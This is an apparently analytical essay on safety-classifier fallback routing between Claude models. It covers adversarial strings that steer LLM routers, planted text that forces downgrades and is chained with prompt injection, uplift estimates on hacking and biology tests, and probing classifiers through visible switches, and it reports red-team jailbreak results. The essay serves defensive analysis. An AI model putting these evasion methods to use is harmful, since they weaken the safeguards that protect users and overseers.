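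When the researchers had full knowledge of a router, they could add strings of odd text to requests so that 73% to 100% of those that would have gone to the weak model went to the strong one instead. Strings made for one router also worked on others about 70% of the time on average, although in one combination the rate was only 16%. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the share of correct answers on school maths problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, because the strings usually did not affect GPT-4's answers.

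The team then tried the strings on commercial routers without knowing how the routers worked. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the weak model's requests to the strong one, and the average bill rose to about 1.7 times its original level. They were less effective on NotDiamond, where they moved 15% to 21% in the main test, but that router already sent 82% of ordinary requests to the strong model. On OpenRouter, some strings moved every request to GPT-4o, which increased the cost more than eightfold, while others had no effect.

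A filter that measured how unnatural the text was caught 97% of requests containing the strings for one router, and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. After the researchers changed their search to favour more natural strings, the filter, at the same setting, caught none of the altered requests in one example. They considered having another language model inspect or rewrite each request, but judged this too expensive for a system meant to save money. A provider that uses routing for safety can justify paying for a second classifier, as Anthropic does, if a missed attack could be very harmful.

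*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to three aims an attacker might have. The attacker might raise the victim's costs by sending easy requests to the strong model, lower the quality of answers by sending hard requests to the weak model, or get past the strong model's guardrails by sending harmful requests to a weak model that is more likely to comply. The attacker is the user in the third case, but in the first two the attacker intercepts an honest user's requests and adds text to them.

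The team tested all three on RouteLLM's routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The table gives the share of requests that moved to the attacker's preferred model when the attacker could see the router's scores.

| Aim | Test requests | BERT | Matrix factorisation | Similarity | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | Maths problems | 98.6% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 85.8% |
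| Lower quality | Maths problems | 74.2% | 94.8% | 71.4% | 10.4% |
| Weaker guardrails | Jailbreak prompts | 23.4% | 92.4% | 44.8% | 8.7% |

The matrix factorisation router was affected most when attackers steered requests to the weak model. Its score on the maths problems fell from 38 to 15.1, and the share of jailbreak prompts that produced harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. On the Llama router, the same attack on the guardrails slightly reduced the number of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding text tends to make a request look more complex, which helps attackers reach the strong model but makes it harder to reach the weak one.

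They also cite a case in which an attacker reportedly got a harmful request past GPT-5's safeguards by steering it to a cheaper, less secure model. Their source is a blog post by Adversa AI, a security company, so the case is weaker evidence than their own experiments.

How much of this applies to fallback depends on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack wants the stronger model, as in the first row of the table, but has to make a dangerous request look harmless rather than make an easy one look hard. The attacker could use the same basic method, searching for text that changes a classifier's score. However, the routers in these studies had little or no protection against such attacks, and the most successful attackers could see the routers' scores. Anthropic's probe uses Claude's internal activations, which outsiders cannot see, and the company trains its classifiers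 on known attacks. Testers found few serious vulnerabilities in the system guarding Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the success rates above 85% on cost routers are a poor guide to how well Anthropic's classifiers resist attack. The classifiers can still fail, as the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June showed.

The attack on guardrails matters less for Claude. A user who thinks Opus would be easier to jailbreak can select it from the menu, so they gain nothing by tricking Fable 5's classifier into switching. The attack is more serious in a system that chooses the model automatically and doesn't let users pick one.

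Safety routing may also reverse which is easier, pushing requests up to a more capable model or down to a less capable one. Strange text makes a cost router rate a request as complex and send it up. A safety classifier may classify the same text as an attempted jailbreak, which would send the request down. With a wide decision boundary as well, causing a fallback could be much easier than preventing one.

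### Detecting manipulated requests

Zhang and colleagues built a defence, also called RerouteGuard, that uses a small classifier to examine each request before it reaches the router. The classifier compares the request with four normal requests and predicts in each case whether the two belong to the same category. A majority vote of these predictions determines whether the request goes through.

In tests with equal numbers of normal and manipulated requests, RerouteGuard classified almost all of them correctly. It took about 0.009 seconds per request and correctly classified 96% of a separate set of difficult but honest requests. A version that judged each request alone, without comparing it with normal requests, did well on open-ended questions similar to its training data but flagged more than 85% of normal multiple-choice and maths questions. Prompt Guard, an existing filter for jailbreaks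 and hidden instructions, caught most manipulated requests but also flagged nearly all the normal ones. Safety classifiers could fail in the same way, because they also have to deal with honest requests unlike those in their training data.

The tests are less informative about how RerouteGuard would perform on everyday traffic, where manipulated requests are rare. The paper gives RerouteGuard's average false positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. If the true rate is 2.5% and one request in 1,000 is manipulated, RerouteGuard would flag about 25 ordinary requests for every manipulated one. A cost router could limit the harm by sending flagged requests to the weak model instead of blocking them, which would be a form of fallback used to protect a budget. Shafran and colleagues also mention this option for their filter.

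Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. Those who could see only RerouteGuard's scores failed completely. Those with full access to its internals succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% with no defence. This supports keeping a classifier's internals secret, but secrecy is less reliable when attackers can query the system for months.

### Forced downgrades

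An attacker may also want to get someone else's request flagged, which is possible because Anthropic's classifiers check more than the user's own messages. For example, a developer might ask an AI agent to update a program, and the agent might open a public code library where someone has planted text about building malware. The classifier may then flag the exchange and a weaker model would take over, even though the developer asked for nothing dangerous.

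Triggering a safety classifier could be easier than tricking a cost router. Shafran and colleagues needed an automated search to find text that changed a router's decision. Ordinary writing on a dangerous subject might be enough to trigger a safety classifier, because the classifier is supposed to detect that subject.

The switch could also last, because the Claude apps and the API's sticky routing both tend to keep a conversation on the fallback model. If the user switches back, the planted text may trigger the classifier again.

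An attacker might trigger the downgrade only to slow down a competitor's work, or as the first step in a larger attack. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a web page can contain hidden instructions for an agent to leak data or damage files. If the fallback model is more likely to obey such instructions, an attacker could plant one piece of text to trigger the downgrade and another to take control of the weaker model. Whether this would work depends on how well each model resists hidden instructions, which is separate from how much it knows about hacking or biology. A provider that picks a fallback model for its lack of dangerous skills therefore also needs to check how easily attackers can manipulate it.

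Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Shafran and colleagues indicate that attackers can push requests down to a weaker model. Shafran and colleagues ran a version of their attack with this aim, using full knowledge of the routers. On three of RouteLLM's routers, it sent the weak model 48% to 80% of the maths problems and 24% to 67% of the open-ended questions that would otherwise have gone to the strong model. The Llama router was again the exception, with no more than 5% moved on any benchmark.

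Neither team tested text planted in a document or web page. Shafran and colleagues added their strings directly to the requests and left indirect attacks for future research. In the experiments on lower quality, the attacker intercepts the victim's traffic, which is usually harder than publishing a web page. The experiments make forced downgrades plausible, but they don't show how often planted text would trigger a safety classifier or how much damage would follow.

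The damage also depends on the gap in ability between the two models. The gap was very large in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-4o scored 58 on the maths problems and Mixtral scored 14. A developer whose agent drops from Fable 5 to Opus 5 might hardly notice on a short coding task, since the two models have similar scores on one coding benchmark. But planted text about hacking would send the work to the older Opus 4.8, and the loss would probably be greater on a long and difficult task.

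For the victim of planted text, fallback is better than most of the alternatives because it lets the agent keep working. If the classifier caused a refusal instead, the text could stop the agent altogether. Suspension could be even worse if the provider counts text from outside sources as suspicious activity. The drawback of fallback is that an agent running overnight may finish the job with the weaker model before anyone notices.

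If a provider ignored outside text, a malicious user could put a dangerous request in a file and tell the model to follow it. The provider could instead give more weight to what the model is about to produce. A summary of a report on malware is different from working malware, even if both come from the same file. Judging each answer together with its prompt should help separate the two, but it would not prevent a flag raised before the model has written anything.

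Developers can limit the damage by monitoring the API's record of which model answered and stopping sensitive jobs when the model changes unexpectedly. They can also have a separate subagent read untrusted pages. If a page triggers a fallback, the main agent can then stay on the stronger model, provided that the subagent doesn't pass along the text that triggered it.

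## How much risk the weaker model removes

Anthropic has run its stronger and weaker models on the same hacking tests. The gap in scores is a rough measure of how much capability an attacker loses when the fallback model, Opus, answers instead of Fable. Nobody can directly observe how much more harm a malicious user could do with the stronger model. The gap is very large on some tests and close to zero on others.

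### A simple model

Suppose an attacker wants to do one thing, such as write a working exploit for a browser. Let

- s be the attacker's chance of success with the stronger model,
- w the chance with the fallback model,
- b the chance with the best freely available alternative, and
- m the classifier's miss rate.

The alternative could be a search engine, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run with no classifier in the way.

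If the provider refuses every flagged request, the attacker succeeds with probability

m·s + (1 − m)·b

Either the classifier misses the request and the stronger model does the work, or the classifier catches it and the attacker goes elsewhere. Under fallback, an attacker whom the classifier catches can also use the fallback model, and will pick whichever option is better:

m·s + (1 − m)·max(w, b)

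Only the last term differs, so fallback is riskier than refusal only where the fallback model outperforms what is freely available. In that case, fallback raises the attacker's chance of success by (1 − m)·(w − b) compared with refusal, and lowers it by (1 − m)·(s − w) compared with no safeguard. The reduction therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the gap between the two models.

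The miss rate in these formulas applies to a whole task, not to a single request. A long hacking task can take hundreds of requests, and one flag may be enough to move the work to the weaker model, so the miss rate for the task can be much lower than the rate for one request. Repeated attempts at the task raise an attacker's chance of success. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of getting through at least once, but real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that catches one version of a request tends to catch similar ones.

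### What the hacking tests show

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, so Mythos 5's scores with the safeguards off can stand for s. Opus 4.8's scores can stand for w. In June 2026, Anthropic published results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on four tests.

In the Firefox test, the model receives 50 categories of crashes in an old version of the browser and must turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 "flags" for progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. OSS-Fuzz covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, and the model gets no hints about where a flaw might be. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which the model must reproduce a known flaw from a description.

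The last two columns below apply the formulas with illustrative values of 5% for the miss rate and zero for b. The value for b is almost certainly too low, which makes refusal look better than it is.

| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | After fallback | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 12.8% | 4.4% |
| ExploitBench, share of flags captured | 78% | 40% | 41.9% | 3.9% |
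| OSS-Fuzz, able to corrupt memory or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 18.9% | 1.6% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 80.0% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| CyberGym, flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 4.2% |

On the Firefox test, the attacker's chance of success with fallback is 12.8%, of which 4.4 percentage points come from missed requests (0.05 × 88.4%) and 8.4 from requests sent to Opus 4.8 (0.95 × 8.8%). Fallback reduces the attacker's chance of success by about 86% on this test and by about 6% on CyberGym.

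The test results differ so much because the tests measure different stages of an attack. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw from a description and not far behind at making software crash, but it is much worse at turning a crash into something an attacker can use. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the processor but rarely produced a full exploit. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 took complete control of the program's execution on 13 targets, while Opus 4.8's best result was a single run two grades lower.

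Fallback should therefore most hinder people who cannot write exploits themselves. A skilled exploit writer who needs new flaws loses much less, because Opus 4.8 found a crash in more than 60% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. That attacker would still have to work out which crashes are useful, but has the skill to do so.

Cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% would lower the Firefox figure from 12.8% to 9.6%, but the CyberGym figure only from 78.4% to 78.2%. On Firefox, when the miss rate is below about 9%, Opus 4.8 accounts for more of the remaining risk than the misses do, so a provider would gain more from choosing a weaker fallback model than from improving the classifier.

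### What the scores leave out

A benchmark score does not measure harm. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to break. ExploitBench gives the model the patch for each flaw, which shows where to look. An attacker with a finished exploit may also fail at another part of the attack or get caught.

The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic quotes, tested Mythos 5 on complete attacks against simulated company networks, starting from inside them. The model completed the attack on one weakly defended network in six of ten attempts. It did not complete the attacks on a harder network with basic defences or on an industrial control system. The networks were small and had no defenders who could respond. The institute compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but not with Opus 4.8, so its results give no value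 of w for a complete attack.

Opus 4.8's own safeguards reduce the risk because they can block a request that has just fallen back to it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The ExploitBench scores come from runs with all safeguards off, so they overstate what an attacker would achieve. If Opus 4.8's safeguards stopped half of the flagged attempts, w would fall from 40% to 20%, and the figure after fallback from 41.9% to 22.9%. The actual share they would stop is hard to guess. They are clearly weaker than Fable's, since an automated attacker at Anthropic completed 57% of a set of mostly simple offensive tasks on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5.

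The refusal column has a more basic problem because an attacker whom Fable refuses can send the same request to Opus 4.8, either by selecting it from the menu or through the API. If b includes Opus 4.8, then b is at least as high as w, and refusal leaves the same 12.8% on Firefox as fallback does. Refusal has the advantage shown in the table only if the provider also withdraws the weaker model or guards it better. This is the best answer to the worry that fallback helps attackers whom a refusal would have stopped. The risk comes from selling Opus 4.8 with its present safeguards, and as long as it is on general sale, fallback only saves attackers the small effort of switching models.

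### Does Fable 5 add anything to Opus 4.8?

In the June system card, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cybersecurity tasks relative to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 should perform almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers fired consistently in every cybersecurity evaluation and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. It therefore published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.

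The simple model supports this with respect to the miss rate. Fable's advantage over Opus 4.8 is m·(s − w), the miss rate times the gap between the two models. On ExploitBench, 407 of 410 attempts were flagged, a miss rate of 0.7%. The gap is 38 percentage points, so the advantage is about 0.3 points. Even a miss rate of 5% would give only 1.9 points.

But those flags came after an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300. A turn is roughly one step of the model's work, such as running a command and reading the result. The simple model assumes that one AI model does the whole task, but in these runs Fable 5 did the early work, and in normal use Opus 4.8 would have continued from there.

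Call Opus 4.8's chance of success from that position v. The risk after fallback becomes

m·s + (1 − m)·max(v, b)

If Fable's early turns don't help Opus 4.8, v equals w and Anthropic's conclusion holds. If they raise Opus 4.8's share of ExploitBench flags halfway to Mythos 5's, from 40% to 59%, the result at a 5% miss rate is about 60% instead of 42%. No published evidence shows an effect this large. But the example shows that v matters far more than the miss rate over the range of miss rates that seems likely, since raising the miss rate from 0.7% to 5% adds less than two points.

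The early turns are probably worth little. ExploitBench provides the patch, so a model likely begins by reading it, studying the surrounding code and reproducing the crash. Opus 4.8 can do much of this unaided, and captures between five and six flags on average. Opus also does not receive Fable's internal reasoning when it takes over.

On the other hand, Opus 4.8 is weak at turning partial control into a full exploit, and it may lack a correct diagnosis or a good plan, either of which can fit in a paragraph. Even without streaming, the turns before the flag stay in the conversation, because the API discards only the interrupted answer. Any notes or test programs that Fable saved would normally still be in the working folder. Some attempts may also have gone on much longer than the average of 27. Late flags would fit one outside tester's report to Anthropic that the classifiers detected the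 overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared.

At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on cybersecurity evaluations run in a mode that blocks flagged responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The evaluations did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

Fable 5 may work for 27 turns and show no progress because it spends them on preparation that earns no points, or because the test scores only what the model has when the block comes, however much it has learned by then. In either case, the result is good evidence that Fable 5 does not reach a dangerous outcome by itself before the classifiers step in. It is not evidence about v, because a half-finished exploit scores nothing in blocking mode, and measuring its value to a second model requires having a second model try to finish it.

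A mixed run, in which Fable 5 starts an attack and Opus 4.8 continues it after the flag, would show how much risk the weaker model removes. Neither the June system card nor the September one for Fable 5.1 gives a cybersecurity score for such a run. The June card's summary says that where the classifiers trigger, Fable 5 "obtains similar scores to Opus 4.8", so Anthropic may have run tests that it did not publish. But in the cybersecurity chapter, Anthropic presents the similarity as a consequence of the classifiers firing.

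Anthropic tested the combined system for Fable 5.1 by running about 720 simulated investigations with fallback switched on. Switching made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, including the overall score for misaligned behaviour, because the Opus models are somewhat less well aligned. Anthropic added that these models are less able to give uplift, but the audit measures a model's willingness to help with misuse, not whether the help would work.

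Running ExploitBench in the same way would be simple. Opus 4.8 could do the whole task in one set of runs and take over from Fable 5 in another. In a useful third set, Opus 4.8 would take over from 27 turns of its own work, to check that any gain came from Fable and not from the interruption. Until somebody publishes such results, Anthropic's "no uplift" is a plausible inference about honest test runs, but one step of that inference is untested.

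The September version of the claim may also be too broad. Anthropic repeats that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cybersecurity tasks relative to Opus 4.8, but it also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, without switching models. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 produced a crash or better in 78.7% of trials, compared with 61.5% of targets for Opus 4.8 in June. If that difference carries over to searching source code, Fable 5.1 helps more than Opus 4.8 with that task. The conclusion should cover only the tasks the classifiers are meant to flag, such as writing exploits.

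The change is easy to defend. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not, and it still blocks searches of compiled programs. The formula also supports the change. Opus 5, which anyone can use to scan source code, scored 79.4% on the same OSS-Fuzz measure, so b was already as high as s, and switching models would have annoyed defenders without withholding anything. However, Fable 5.1 may now do more of the early work on an attack before anything triggers a switch, which makes the missing measurement of v more important.

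### Biology

No test in biology gives a success rate like the one for Firefox exploits. Nobody can ethically check whether a model's plan for a weapon would work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not validate Mythos 5's designs in the laboratory. It relies instead on knowledge tests, design exercises and expert opinion. These provide a fair amount of evidence about the stronger model, but little about the gap between it and the fallback model.

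The knowledge gap between the models is small. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult virology questions, some with images. In June, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, while human experts averaged 0.221. With a 5% miss rate, an attacker would score about 0.47, about twice the expert average. The gap narrowed further when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on an updated version of the test. On the old version, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5, the fallback model, scored higher at 0.59.

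Another test, on the steps needed to obtain a virus, has two tasks. On one of them, Mythos 5 unexpectedly scored 0.77, below the older Opus 4.7 at 0.82. Anthropic attributed this to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers that leave out details the marking scheme gives credit for, rather than to a real loss of ability. That may well be right, but if brevity can lower a model's score, the test is not much use for estimating s − w.

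The models differ more on tasks that require judgement. In one test, they predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Some runs included training data from a different strain, which could mislead a model that relied on it too heavily. With this data, Opus 4.8 did worse than it had without the data, and worse than a standard biology program that didn't use it. Mythos 5's performance held steady. This fits Anthropic's main argument for using Opus 5 as the fallback, which is about long research projects rather than knowledge.

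The strongest evidence about Mythos 5 comes from an exercise on defending rice against an engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each worked in a pair with an expert in using language models. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but each pair finished in 16 hours. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

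Neither exercise included teams working with Opus, so neither measured how much of the benefit a fallback model would have kept. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a more recent result from Anthropic's November system card, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders judged that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Taken at face value, the weaker model saved a little over half as much work. However, Opus 5.5 is not the fallback model for biology, and working days saved don't measure the chance of success. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of its upper danger threshold for biology, but complains that nobody knows what result would have crossed it.

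Experts also disagree about the same model. Three chemists used a scale from 0 to 4 to rate the help Mythos 5.1 gave them. Two rated it as comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it a 0. When raters differ this much, a panel of three would struggle to detect a moderate gap between Mythos and Opus.

Anthropic claims only that Opus 5's overall risk in this area does not exceed that of Mythos 5. This claim puts an upper limit on w. Fallback removes much risk only if w is well below s, which is a stronger claim with less published support.

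Who the attacker is matters even more in biology than in hacking. Anthropic distinguishes between helping people with basic training make known weapons and helping expert teams develop new ones. Fable 5 and the Opus models all have an older set of classifiers that block a narrow range of requests about known weapons outright. Such a flagged request should therefore fail on the fallback model too, and w depends more on those classifiers than on Opus's ability in biology.

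The wider fallback in biology is aimed mostly at expert teams. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up such a team's work on a new weapon and materially raise its chance of success, even though the model fell short of the upper threshold. A low miss rate is also hardest to achieve against these teams, because sophisticated actors, Anthropic warns, know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic also thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. Theft would bypass the classifier and the fallback entirely, which is equivalent to a miss rate of 100%.

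Routing probably does more against a capable private group that has laboratory skills but cannot steal a model. Losing the stronger model's judgement on a long project could be a real setback for that group, though its size is unknown. Because the worst outcome is so much worse than a stolen file, even a w only slightly above b could be a good reason to prefer refusal, provided that the group could not get the same help by selecting Opus directly.

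### How the comparison changes over time

All four quantities in the formula change as providers release new models. The Firefox test shows most clearly how fast they change. Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, and Opus 5 did so in 52.4%. Anthropic reports 98.0% for Mythos 5.1 in September.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the fallback model as the most recent Opus. If it had followed that rule for cybersecurity, the release of Opus 5 would have raised the remaining risk on Firefox from 12.8% to 54.2% without any change to Fable or its classifier. Instead, Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the cybersecurity fallback. On the same assumptions, the remaining risk for Fable 5.1 is 13.3% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and would be 54.7% with Opus 5.

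Leaving dangerous material out of a fallback model's training slows its progress at hacking but doesn't prevent it, because general programming skill brings a good deal of hacking skill with it. Anthropic seems to have tried this approach with Opus 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's relative weakness in hacking and biological threats partly to Anthropic having avoided relevant training. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cybersecurity tasks, and says its skill there probably comes from general improvement. The approach worked in part, since Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, but its success rate on Firefox was still six times that of Opus 4.8.

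The alternative is to keep an old model in service, which holds w steady while s rises. But as the gap grows, honest users lose more capability each time the classifier flags them by mistake. The same pressure has already added a level of fallback in biology, where Opus 5.5 needs a fallback model and Opus 5 does not.

Open-weight models change b, and nobody can recall them or add a classifier once people have downloaded them. In this model, uplift is the attacker's chance of success minus b. For fallback this gives

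uplift = m·(s − b) + (1 − m)·max(w − b, 0)

For refusal, only the first term applies. The table applies this to the Firefox scores for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, again with a 5% miss rate, for several possible values of b. Here b excludes Opus 4.8, so the figures show what Anthropic's models add to everything else an attacker could use.

| Success with the best alternative | Attacker's chance after fallback | Uplift with fallback | Uplift with refusal |
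|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.8% | 12.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 5% | 12.8% | 7.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 8.8% | 12.8% | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 50% | 51.9% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 88.4% | 88.4% | 0 points | 0 points |

Once an open-weight model matches Opus 4.8's success rate of 8.8%, refusing a flagged request is no safer than passing it to Opus 4.8, because an attacker can get the same help from the open-weight model. This is true even if the open-weight model is still behind Fable. The classifier is still useful at that point because it keeps the attacker from Fable's much higher success rate. It loses its value only as b approaches s.

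Anthropic's published comparisons are a poor guide to b. Its June results for ExploitBench include one model from another company, GPT-5.5, which captured 34% of the flags against 40% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 is not open-weight, but the UK AI Security Institute called it the strongest fully public model it had tested. If open-weight models were no better than GPT-5.5 at the time, b was at most 34% on this test. In that case, fallback left an attacker at least 5.7 points better off than refusal would have, ignoring the option of using Opus 4.8 directly.

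That bound is six months old and has very likely changed. Opus 5 passed Opus 4.8's Firefox score by a wide margin within one generation and without special training, so there is little reason to expect open-weight developers to struggle to reach 8.8%. To know whether fallback still carries any extra risk, a provider would have to run the best open-weight models on the same tests as its fallback model, and repeat the comparison whenever either one changes. Anthropic has already dropped CyberGym because the top models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. On tasks like CyberGym's, Opus 4.8 was almost as good as the stronger model from the start, so switching to it removed very little risk at any value of b.

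## What the switch reveals about the classifier

An attacker can raise a classifier's miss rate by learning how it decides. The sender can tell whether the classifier flagged a request by seeing whether Claude Fable answers it or visibly hands it to an Opus model. The category label in an API response also shows which subject caused the flag. For example, a request about software for a virology laboratory might be marked "bio" rather than "cyber". Honest developers can use this information to reword harmless requests that were flagged, and attackers can use it to reword theirs.

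### How yes-or-no answers add up

A very simple classifier might count the technical terms in a request and flag the request if the count exceeds a secret limit, which is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. To find the limit, a sender first submits a request with 512 technical terms. If the classifier flags it, the limit is 511 or less; otherwise, it is 512 or more. Each further request tests the middle of the remaining range and halves the possibilities again, so the sender finds the limit after ten requests.

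Each of those answers carries one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. In ordinary use, if a classifier flags 5% of requests, the outcome of a typical request carries only about 0.29 bits, because the sender could usually have guessed it.

Real requests are much harder to search through because they vary in many ways at once. Suppose the classifier used two features with 1,024 levels each, and the limit for the first depended on the level of the second. The sender would need a separate ten-step search for each level of the second feature, or about 10,000 requests in total. With three features, the total would be about 10 million. Language has far more than three features, and outsiders don't know which ones affect the classifier's score.

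Inconsistent results slow the search too. Anthropic's classifiers check answers as well as requests, and the model may answer the same request differently, so a borderline request can get through once and fall back the next time. According to Anthropic, ALICE, one of the firms that tested the safeguards before Fable 5's launch, found that they blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently. At best, the ten-step search takes about 19 requests if one result in ten is misleading and about 84 if three in ten are.

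The boundary also changes over time. Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier in June 2026, narrowed its biology classifier in August, and changed the cybersecurity rules again in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after the September change. Each change makes some of what an attacker has learned about the boundary out of date. But when a provider loosens a classifier, most requests that used to get through probably still do, so a gap that an attacker has found is likely to close only when the provider tightens the classifier.

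All this makes the whole boundary hard to map, but an attacker needs only one gap. Real boundaries are also less arbitrary than the counting example suggests. A classifier learns general patterns from examples, and another model can learn similar patterns from the classifier's decisions. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders can closely approximate a guardrail using only its observed decisions. An attacker with a good copy could practise on it without the provider seeing the attempts. A copy of Fable's safeguards might be less accurate, because outsiders cannot see the probe's inputs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has shown that knowing only whether each request was flagged can be enough to find a bypass.

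### What fallback adds to a refusal

A refusal and a fallback both reveal that the classifier flagged the request. With a fallback, the sender also gets an answer from Opus, which may contain part of what they wanted, so a failed probe is less of a waste. This advantage is small as long as the sender can select Opus from the menu.

Fallback can slow probing slightly. When sticky routing sends requests straight to the fallback model, an attacker learns nothing from them about the stronger model's classifier and has to open a new conversation to learn more.

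Suspending accounts makes probing much harder. If each flag had a 2% chance of ending in suspension, an account would last for 50 flags on average, and the attacker would then need a new one. But a provider can reasonably suspend users for flags only if the flags are good evidence of bad intent. Because of the safety margin, many flagged requests are harmless, so suspending users after a few flags would lock out honest biologists and programmers. The wider the margin, the less reasonable it is to charge or punish people for crossing it.

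A provider could also hide the switch. Anthropic tried something close to this at the June launch, when its safeguard against helping to develop competing models operated without notifying users. Anthropic expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After complaints, the company made the safeguard visible and apologised. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as saying that "invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. According to LeoDex, Anthropic also acknowledged that visible safeguards are easier to bypass, so the classifier has to flag more requests to stay effective.

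This is the clearest sign from a provider that the leaked bit matters. It also gives honest users more false positives, though Anthropic has not said how many. Hiding the switch would protect the classifier only as long as attackers could not detect it from the answers.

### Tests of Fable 5's safeguards

Before launch, Anthropic said it expected the cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw or building ransomware, and gave some to outside testers. Older Claude models could usually complete these tasks, so a failure would probably be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

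| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on one task each |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
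| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's classifiers | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |

The bug bounty involved by far the most attempts, but it is weaker evidence about Fable 5 than one might expect from that total. Nearly all of the attempts were against Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits and adds that identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable. The two successful jailbreaks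 were on simpler, more dual-use tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The institute described these results as interim. Because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks in a short testing period, it warned against judging Fable 5's safeguards against those of other models by how long the testers took.

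The best evidence about the leak comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, because it had feedback that bug bounty participants could not fully use. Anthropic built it from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. When a classifier blocked the attacker, it could return to an earlier point or start again. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers therefore held up well even though the attacker could see every block and retry.

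The 5% figure could overstate or understate the risk. Some of the tasks were as basic as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic notes that they do not represent real hacking. At launch, the company had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. But the attacker had only 400 turns, while a criminal group could keep going for weeks. Anthropic also did not publish a run in which the attacker got no feedback about blocks, so readers can't tell how much the visible flag helped.

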